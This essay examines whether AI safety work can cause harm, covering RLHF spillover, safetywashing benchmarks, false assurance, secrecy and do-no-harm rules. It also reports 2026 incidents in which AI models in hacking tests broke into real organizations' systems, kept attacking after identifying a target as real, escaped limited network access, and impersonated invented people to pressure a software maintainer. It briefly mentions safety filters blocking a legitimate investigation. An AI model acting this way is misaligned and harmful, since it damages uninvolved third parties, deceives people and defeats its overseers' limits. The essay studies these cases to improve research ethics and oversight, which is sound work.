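OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. People with no technical knowledge could type a question and usually get a polite, relevant answer. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that practical safety work of this kind greatly speeds up AI. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, Nielsen thinks newspapers would still be mentioning AI only briefly on their inside pages. He compares such methods to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded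 at random, so without the mechanism there would be no nuclear threat.

Christiano defended the work on RLHF in 2023. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of supervision until somebody has built the simple solutions and seen how they fail. He also thought the work had added little to AI capabilities, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF before long. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while it lasted, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

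Christiano's other argument is that without RLHF, people would have underestimated the models for longer. This would have left what AI researchers call an overhang, a gap between what models could do and what people had got them to do. Progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later, when people discovered their mistake.

One critic replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added something like $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He added that if we credited every comparable decision with an effect this large, the total would be many times the actual investment.

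The same critic argued more convincingly that supporters of RLHF had been inconsistent. They credited their work with its benefits but dismissed its harms by saying that others would have done the work anyway. An honest estimate has to make the same assumption about both. If another laboratory would have developed the method two years later, the work gained two years of safety lessons and also caused two years of spillover.

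### Do small speed-ups compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a direct reply to Christiano, argues that a small early advance can have large effects later because each advance helps produce the next. Small contributions to capabilities would also add up quickly if every safety researcher excused their own. Money and prestige already reward capabilities work, so plausible excuses for it are easy to find, and the essay concludes that only an overwhelming case should justify it.

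In the comments, readers disputed the essay's mathematics. Suppose capability doubles every year. A discovery that raises it by 5% brings every later milestone forward by log₂(1.05) = 0.07 years, or about 26 days. That shift is the same whether the discovery comes ten years or one year before a dangerous milestone, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. One reader also noted that the "small" boost in the essay's graph equals between a third and a half of the time left before catastrophe.

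The compounding argument does better if growth speeds up as capability rises. Take the equation

dC/dt = kC²

in which C would become infinite on a definite date. A 5% boost ten years before that date brings it forward by about 174 days, while the same boost one year before brings it forward by only 17. Nothing real becomes infinite, but the equation shows why early contributions matter more when AI helps to build better AI.

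Nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of RLHF, and the figures of a few days and $10 billion are both guesses. But the researchers could have foreseen the kind of harm, if not its size, because a method that gets a system to do what people want will also help to sell it.

### Comparing safety with capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a way to check a project for spillover, using the example of a model, A, and two improved versions. Model B scores higher than A on a measure of safety and the same on general capabilities. Model C scores higher on both. Model B is a clear improvement, but the overall effect of model C is uncertain, because a more capable system may avoid accidents and may also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

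They ask researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognizing images or scores in video games. A project should improve safety relative to capabilities, and a more cautious researcher should try to leave capabilities unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example of safety research that can be separated from capabilities is anomaly detection, which lets a system notice inputs unlike those in its training. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without making the classifier noticeably more accurate. Truthfulness is harder to separate. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging its own uncertainty better, or by being more honest. Since knowing more facts is a general capability, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on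 the other two. They have a similar worry about training on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study the dangers of future ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied without them, and that others in the field will build them anyway. This reply was reasonable when few people worked on safety, but it doesn't help a researcher whose problem appears only in the most capable systems.

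Hendrycks and Mazeika sometimes call the balance between safety and capabilities a ratio, which can mislead if we take it literally. Suppose method X improves safety by 2 points and capabilities by 1, while Y improves safety by 10 and capabilities by 6. X has the better ratio. But if each point of capability adds half as much risk as a point of safety removes, X lowers risk by 1.5 points and Y lowers it by 7. To choose between them, we need to know how dangerous the extra capability is, and that is usually what people disagree about.

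RLHF also shows that testing a safety method only for its effect on general capabilities can miss how it speeds up deployment. A method that stops a chatbot from insulting customers, for example, may bring it to market a year sooner without changing its exam scores.

### Safety benchmarks that track capabilities

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a company can train a larger model, score higher and present the result as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues call this safetywashing (*Safetywashing*, 2024).

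The team first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score. They collected the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, and used principal component analysis to find the single combination of results that differed most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

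| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
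| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoids biased guesses | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

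Intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks will track capabilities. Ren and colleagues give the example of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration error had only a 20% correlation with accuracy. Another measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation because it combines calibration with accuracy. The Brier score is a fair way to compare two methods of calibrating the same model, but across different models it mostly measures which one gets more answers right.

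These correlations show that more capable models score higher on TruthfulQA and ETHICS, not that work on those benchmarks makes models more capable. A researcher might still find a way to raise the score without changing anything else. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important for safety, but the correlation suggests that it will improve with ordinary progress, so a safety researcher has less to add. On this reasoning, safety work is most useful where the correlation is negative, as with sycophancy, because ordinary progress makes the problem worse. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the figures may be different for current ones.

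### False assurance

A safety measure can also do harm by persuading a company to release a system that is still dangerous. Suppose a system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if released, and safety work cuts this to 2%, which the developer considers low enough to release it. If the developer would have released the system anyway, the work has lowered the risk by eight percentage points, but if the system's obvious faults would have stopped the release, the work has raised the risk from zero to 2%.

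More generally, let q be the probability that the developer would have released the system without the safety work. The work lowers the risk if

q × 10% > 2%, that is, if q > 20%.

In a competitive industry, q is probably well above 20%, which favors doing the work. But if the work removes visible faults and leaves hidden ones, the developer may believe the risk has fallen to 2% when it is still 8%. The work would then help only if q were above 80%.

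Weak evidence about safety can create mistaken confidence, as can weak safety measures. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed the section on automated AI research in a February 2026 risk report by the AI developer Anthropic and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, among other problems. The conclusion may still have been correct, but a reader who relied on the report would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

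A measure that works where its designers test it may also fail elsewhere. *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the safety of language models in English and Italian and found most of them less safe in Italian. It then tested several remedies. Training on English examples of safe answers sometimes failed to improve a model's behavior in Italian, and it made some models worse. A developer who tested only in English could have missed this. Giving the model better instructions was simpler and generally worked.

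The evidence does not support the claim that alignment made AI systems less safe in 8 of 16 languages. Failure-First, an AI safety research project, repeats the claim to support a "Hippocratic Principle", which would require developers to check, before using a safety measure, whether it could make things worse. The claim comes from *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* by Fukui (2026), a psychiatrist, whose experiment tested a written instruction rather than safety training. The experiment put ten simulated characters, all run by the same language model, in a residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive. Some of the characters received a short instruction in English to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people.

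Fukui scored the conversations with an index that rose with sexual words and passages marked as private thoughts, and fell with protective words. In eight languages, the index was higher when all ten characters had the instruction than when none did. But when Fukui also included groups in which only some characters had it, the trend across those eight languages was close to zero and not statistically significant. The difference between these languages and the other eight came entirely from the marks of private thought, and putting more thoughts in brackets does not make a character more dangerous. The increase Fukui found in Japanese also did not appear in two other models. Developers should still check for side effects, but the Italian results are a better reason to do so.

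### Talent, money and politics

People who warn that AI could become extremely powerful also advertise it. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which became three of the leading AI developers. Courses and grants for safety researchers also train people who may later work on capabilities. The net effect is hard to estimate, because other investors and engineers might have built similar companies a little later, with less interest in safety.

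A safety research program can be hard to stop once people earn their living from it, because they have a reason to defend it and outsiders may not know enough to judge whether they are right. This weakens an argument supporters sometimes make, that we should continue safety research even if we doubt its value because it is easier to stop a program than to start one.

Political work could backfire. Campaigners might turn AI safety into a partisan cause and lose half the public, or secure a badly designed law that makes the problem worse. Putting AI under the control of a few organizations could help an authoritarian government, while spreading it widely could help criminals. These dangers are plausible, but their size is mostly guesswork because nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign.

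Whether safety research helps or harms also depends on political conditions. Making a system reliably obey its user makes it safer if the user is decent, but a dictator would want the same obedience. Researchers who work on obedience therefore need some idea of who will be giving the orders. More speculatively, future AI systems may be capable of suffering, in which case methods for controlling them could harm them.

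### Keeping results private

A researcher who fears spillover can do the work and keep the results private. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, decided to keep most new results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them. Nate Soares of MIRI later encouraged people who study the inner workings of models to keep their research closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggested choosing safer topics or sharing risky results only with selected people.

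*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* quotes these recommendations and argues against them. According to the essay, one person's silence can slow AI only slightly, but it deprives other safety researchers of ideas and keeps safety methods from the people who build the most powerful systems. Learning to build a safe general AI involves learning to build a general AI, so a researcher who avoids everything with implications for capabilities may avoid every approach to safety that would work.

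The essay also quotes a later admission that MIRI had been too cautious. Its researchers had held back even in conversation with others in the field because they feared their way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and speed up its work. The person quoted thought the researchers had too little evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

One commenter on the essay defends deciding case by case whether to publish. Suppose a researcher has an idea that, if correct, everyone who builds advanced AI will eventually need to discover. The researcher can keep thinking about it privately and publish after someone else does. This does little harm if the safety work that depends on the idea can also wait. But if that work takes five years and someone else discovers the idea only two years before a dangerous system arrives, the work won't be finished in time.

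Withholding a result also works only if everyone who has it withholds it, which is the problem behind the unilateralist's curse. A researcher who stays silent about something ten other groups already know gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents very little harm.

Companies can give the same reason for secrecy. If a company published detailed evidence of how its models were speeding up its own research, rivals might learn to speed up theirs. But keeping the evidence private also benefits the company commercially, and the public then has to take its safety claims on trust.

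A reviewer who sees everything can reduce this problem. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's published review covered both the redactions and the argument. The review of the February risk report was more limited. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case relied substantially on internal tests and other evidence that the public could not see, and METR did not assess whether withholding that evidence was appropriate. A company that withholds evidence for safety reasons should be willing to let an independent reviewer judge those reasons too.

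### How well can anyone foresee a project's value?

All of this advice depends on researchers being able to tell a helpful project from a harmful one. The commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* who defends deciding case by case admits to never knowing whether those decisions are right, and doesn't expect to find out. Researchers can misjudge even their own schedules. Christiano hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018, and later called that plan about 2.5 times too optimistic.

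Researchers can predict when a project will be finished more easily than whether it will do more harm than good, because its effects may depend on what a company does with the results years later. Most of the argument over RLHF is about such effects, and Christiano and his critics still disagreed about them after ChatGPT came out.

Asking several people can help, as a majority vote did in the example of five laboratories deciding whether to publish. But that example assumed the laboratories made mistakes independently, and reviewers who trained together and work for the same few companies tend to make the same mistakes. A review panel should therefore include people who doubt the whole approach.

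### Choosing a project

An absolute do-no-harm rule would forbid most safety research, because almost any discovery about how AI systems work might help someone build a more dangerous one. A weighted rule may not be much more permissive. If a project is as likely to help as Karnofsky suggests, and the possible good and harm are equally large, the expected benefit is at most 51/49, or 1.04, times the expected harm. Any λ above 0.04 would then rule the project out. If researchers could choose projects well enough that three in four helped, the ratio would be 3, and a project would pass with a λ as high as 2. Whether the rule permits a project therefore depends heavily on how well researchers can predict the effects of their work.

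The narrower rule suits safety research better. It forbids raising a person's overall risk of serious harm without their consent and for other people's benefit. The people endangered by spillover are mostly the people the research is meant to protect. A project satisfies the rule if it leaves them safer on balance, and the researcher has a duty to find out whether it is likely to do so.

A researcher usually has several possible projects. If two would reduce risk by about the same amount, a do-no-harm rule favors the one with less spillover into capabilities. This choice gives up no safety benefit, just as treatment 1 saved as many patients as treatment 2 without killing anyone. Work on sycophancy might be preferable to work on general truthfulness for this reason. The choice is harder when the most promising project also has the most spillover. The researcher should then estimate how much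 sooner the project would bring both its benefits and its dangers, and should measure its effect on capabilities instead of assuming it has none. The researcher should also consider who is likely to use the result first and whether it would make a product easier to sell.

Researchers can wait to decide whether to publish until people outside the project have looked at the results, which is safer because publication can't be undone. If the result is a safety method, the publication should state which models and languages the researcher tested, so that nobody relies on it where it may not work. A researcher tempted to abandon a project for fear of spillover should also ask who will be hurt if nobody solves the problem.

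## Harm to outsiders during safety tests

In 2026, AI systems went beyond the bounds of several tests and broke into the computers of organizations that had not agreed to take part. This harm was much more direct than the harm from spillover, where nobody can say in advance who will suffer.

Developers test a model's hacking ability before they release it to learn what safeguards it needs. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers switch off the filters that would block hacking in a released product, to measure the most the model can do. The test is safe only if the model can't attack anyone else's computers.

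### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into and spread through its internal network over a weekend. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as access keys. Investigators found no tampering with the public models. But the attack log contained more than 17,000 events, and the company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible.

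Commercial AI services blocked requests to analyze the attack log because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a model with published weights instead. This was a small iatrogenic harm, since a safety measure hindered the investigation.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers. The news agency dpa-AFX reported that more than 1,200 agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) were involved. OpenAI says its security team independently noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion when the two companies made contact. The models had also used four accounts on other online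 services.

OpenAI then searched its records for similar behavior. By September 25 it had notified dozens of outside organizations, including governments and universities, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologized for its models' unauthorized access to Australian government websites in June and for handling its response badly. These later cases arose in both training and evaluations, so not all of them are harms of safety testing.

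### Four developers and one testing company

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had supplied a practice environment that was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions said the models had no internet access.

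In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four runs of this test, the model at some point identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but continued the attack anyway. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its network. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it had evidence that the company was real.

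Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on July 23, the day the review began, and started notifying the victims four days later. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, much larger search that traced every case to tests built by the same partner.

Meta's case became public in the first week of August. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed it after the news site The Information broke the story. A letter to Meta from US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the company's disclosure to August 5. A model called Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an unnamed company and, according to the press report that The News repeats, altered its internal systems. Irregular said the cause was the one Anthropic had already described. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its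 models had also exploited a real website in one of Irregular's tests.

Google's models had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* adds that Google had first decided not to publicize them because they had caused no damage. Google confirmed them after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, and said the model had stopped in each case when it found that the company was real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to find and report security weaknesses, but these three companies had not invited anyone.

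### A test with open internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

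In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press a volunteer who maintained the project to approve the code. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing the problem. Nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran, so AISI noticed only because general security monitoring had picked up unusual traffic.

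Anthropic found incidents in six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found them in about one in 12. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because most of Anthropic's runs probably had no open connection, and AISI was running one difficult test, sometimes set up so badly that it led the agent to think there was no legitimate solution. Still, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests can expect some harm even if each test is very unlikely to cause any.

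### How much a do-no-harm rule adds

Most arguments about harm from AI research involve a long chain of events, but in the Hugging Face case the chain was short and the victim identifiable. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the company would have been better off if the test had never happened. A warning could have taught it anything it learned from the intrusion. The test was meant to help prevent attacks of this kind, which makes the result look worse.

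As far as anyone knows, the damage was modest. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* judges that the damage in the July incidents was limited, but warns that the same abilities could do much more. On the counterfactual account, AISI's case may have involved no harm, because the volunteer refused the code, but the agent still deceived a stranger and exposed the project's users to a serious risk.

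Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning is enough to condemn most of these incidents, without a do-no-harm rule. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented its cases or made them less likely, and those precautions take little effort compared with the harm of a break-in. The rule matters more in AISI's case, because the internet access had a purpose. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. Someone who gives extra weight to harm would have demanded a better reason for leaving the connection open.

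### The rules for research on people

Medicine's rules for exposing some people to risk so that others may benefit come from research ethics, not from the ethics of treatment. According to the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, treatment aims only at the good of the patient, while research aims at knowledge that may help other people. A research volunteer may therefore be injured and gain nothing from the study.

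The Belmont Report also discusses "do no harm". It says that Claude Bernard, a nineteenth-century French physiologist, extended the maxim to research and held that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. The report does not go that far. It points out that doctors have to find out which treatments are harmful, and that doing so may put people at risk. AI testers can make the same argument, since they can't learn what a model can do without letting it try.

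Research ethics permits such risks under three main conditions, the first of which is consent. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners, begins by calling the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The Belmont Report adds that people must receive the relevant information and understand it.

The Nuremberg Code also requires that the risk never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. It forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the researchers are themselves the subjects. The Belmont Report counts benefits to society but normally gives special weight to risks and benefits to the subject, which resembles a positive λ. US regulations are stricter for people who can't consent for themselves. A child who stands to gain nothing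 from a study may usually face only minimal risk, which is about the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. The risk may be slightly higher if the study concerns the child's own condition.

The Nuremberg Code left these judgments to the experimenter, but in 1974 the US Congress required institutions that receive federal health research money to have a board review studies on people before they begin. The board must include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, and it can reject a study.

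### What carries over to bystanders

Testers can get consent from the owner of a particular system, such as a company that volunteers to have its defenses tested. But that consent wouldn't cover strangers whom a model might reach along the way, and testers can't get consent from everyone on the internet.

The limit on risk applies better to AI safety tests. A bystander who doesn't know about a test is much like a person who can't consent, so a standard of minimal risk seems fair. Taken literally, though, the standard could permit too much. Companies on the internet face attempted break-ins all the time, so one more could count as minimal risk. Testers should ask how much their test adds to that danger.

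Three other requirements of the Nuremberg Code don't depend on consent. An experiment should seek results that no other method can provide. Researchers should guard against even remote possibilities of injury. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop the experiment if it seems likely to injure someone. A tester who isn't watching can't meet the last requirement, and AISI's agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before anyone intervened.

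Testers can reply that hacking tests may lower the overall risk to every company on the internet, including those that a test occasionally harms, if the tests keep dangerous models off the market. This is a good defense of testing, but it does little to excuse carelessness, because the same companies would have been safer still if the tests had not been accidentally connected to the internet. In most of these cases, the connection served no purpose.

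Existing review boards would probably have missed the problem. US rules define a human subject as a living person whom a researcher studies through interaction or private information, so a hacked company doesn't count. The rules also tell boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Medical reviewers sometimes protect bystanders anyway. In 2017, an ethics panel advising the US National Institutes of Health opposed, for the time being, a plan to infect volunteers with the Zika virus, partly because the volunteers might pass it to sexual partners and unborn children.

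### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover harms that ordinary review boards leave out. Researchers who apply to a participating grant program must describe the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and say how they will reduce those risks. A panel of faculty from different disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. Researchers cannot receive the money until the review is complete.

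In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an evaluation of the review's first year, which covered 41 proposals to a large AI grant program. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse of results, and unrepresentative data. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. Because the survey was small, the true share could plausibly be between 37% and 77%.

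These results show that such a review is practical and that researchers will tolerate it, but not that it prevents harm. The evaluation relied on researchers' reports on their own projects, and people who hope for another grant have some reason to praise the process. The review also depends on control over funding, so a university can require it of grant applicants but not of a company that pays for its own tests.

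A review panel probably wouldn't have prevented the incidents at Irregular, because a panel that reads a proposal can't see that somebody has set up a network wrongly. A technical inspection would be more useful for that. The panel might well have asked AISI why its agents needed access to the whole internet. It would also have had to ask again for each new generation of models, since the answer changed as the models became more capable.

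### The October letter

In October 2026, scientists published an open letter about the break-ins. Dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) later counted 499. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, the author of a standard textbook. The incidents had strengthened calls to slow AI development, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, but the letter's requests were narrower.

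The signatories want organizations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks to "initially default to air gapping" them (cutting them off from outside networks). They also want an international body to set standards for safely giving such models more access. Developers would have to report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public.

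Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to FBC News' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. His view partly overlaps with the letter, which blames some of the incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Isolation is a remedy for engineering failures whether or not they are signs of a more serious threat.

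A public register is the stronger of the two proposals, because voluntary disclosure worked unevenly. Hugging Face could not tell who had attacked it, and two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic looked for incidents and published them within a week of finding them, while Google waited until a newspaper asked. A company that decides for itself whether an incident was harmful enough to disclose has an obvious conflict of interest, and other testers can't learn from mistakes they never hear about. A register would need to protect the victims' identities, at least until they had repaired their systems.

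### What isolation costs

Real attackers use the internet to look up information and download tools. Isolating a model from the internet can protect bystanders during a test, but the model may then seem less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands, and its developer could release it with safeguards too weak to protect the public. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk, and the letter's signatories also consider the balance between access and safety an unsolved problem.

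There are options between a fully open connection and none. AISI plans to let its agents reach only what a test requires, to watch them as they work, and to make staff justify each grant of internet access. Suppose we could measure the benefit of a test and the expected harm to outsiders in the same units:

| Type of test | Benefit | Expected harm | Score with harm aversion λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open internet | 10 | 3 | 7 − 3λ |
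| Limited, monitored access | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 − 0.5λ |
| Complete isolation | 7 | 0 | 7 |

With these invented numbers, limited access is better than an open connection even when λ is zero, and isolation is the best choice only when λ is above 3. The result would change if a model could easily get around the limits, as OpenAI's models did. They had no direct internet access but still found a way out. Until testers have good evidence that partial limits hold, the expected harm in the middle row could be much closer to 3 than to 0.5. This is a good reason to start with isolation and require testers to justify any access.

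## Releasing, delaying and halting AI models

A company can be asked to justify training or releasing a model, much as testers can be asked to justify giving one internet access. Someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough, usually before anyone knows how much harm it will do. That decision often depends on who has to supply the evidence.

### Who has to show what

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. Congress began to require evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness in 1962. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. Most software companies don't need permission to sell a product and can keep selling it until someone shows that it does harm, so inconclusive evidence doesn't stop sales.

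The burden of proof is separate from λ. A regulator who thinks a harm matters no more than an equal benefit can still put the burden on the maker, because the maker knows most about the product and has a financial reason to overlook its faults. But the two ideas are easy to combine, as Nikolic's reading of the medical maxim does.

AI companies' own safety policies fall between drug approval and ordinary software. A company typically lists some dangerous abilities, tests its models for them and promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further with a model that has them. The company itself writes the list, runs the tests and can change the promise. OpenAI moved closer to the drug model in November 2026, when it described its use of safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.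 OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Whoever wants to proceed has to make the case, as a drug company does, but OpenAI itself decides whether the case is good enough.

Three proposals before the US Congress, none of them law, would give all or part of that decision to the government. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because a company would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government would presumably have to find a danger before it could act. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft,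 would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. That liability would give developers a reason to look for dangers before any harm occurs.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules. Until then the company had mostly supported disclosure laws. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles that Amodei proposed in November. Two of them would let the authorities stop a company from training or deploying a model if the model posed an unacceptable risk, or if it was very capable and fell short of the safety standard for its abilities. The authorities would presumably have to demonstrate the unacceptable risk, but in the second case the burden of proof would fall more on the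 company.

Amodei's proposal would also require companies to assess the risk when they start training a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) or using it internally. This seems right, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

The comparison with drugs does not hold for rare disasters. A drug company can give its product to thousands of volunteers and count the injuries, but an AI company cannot measure the risk of catastrophe by counting cases, because even one would be unacceptable. If the law required certainty that a model was safe, no company could meet the burden of proof, and the requirement would amount to a ban. A workable rule has to state how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a company may use to show that its model is below that level.

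### The competition argument

Some of the people who build advanced AI think it could be disastrous. The usual reason they give for building it anyway is the competition argument, which is that a careful company would only leave the field to less careful rivals by holding back. It has several premises:

1. If our company stopped, rivals would build equally powerful systems at about the same time.
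2. Those rivals are less careful than we are.
3. By taking part, we make the whole field safer, either through our own systems or through our influence on others.
4. We don't speed up the race so much that this advantage disappears.
5. So the world is safer if we stay than if we leave.
6. It is permissible to do dangerous work if the world is safer as a result.

The claim that rivals would carry on is the easiest to accept. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report, a laboratory that halts alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that US developers are usually within a few months of one another and rarely lead their Chinese rivals by more than a year. If he is right, one company's departure would probably delay powerful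 AI by months, unless it persuaded others to stop too.

It is hard to know which company is the careful one. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies a version of the golden rule, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) argues that racing ahead because "we are the good guys" fails this test, since every competitor can believe the same about itself. A company's confidence in its own virtue is therefore weak evidence that it is careful. The companies' records don't help much either. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into outsiders' systems in 2026, although the companies differed a good deal in how they disclosed it.

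Supporters of the argument disagree about how a careful company makes the field safer. The blogger Scott Alexander defends what he calls Plan C as a fallback if governments don't agree on a global pause. In Buterin's summary, careful companies race to build up a lead, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use the lead to work on safety. They then release their system just before the careless companies catch up. Amodei rejects this description of Anthropic's strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company aims for a "race to the top" in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push others to copy them. Amodei asks candidates who accept a job because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

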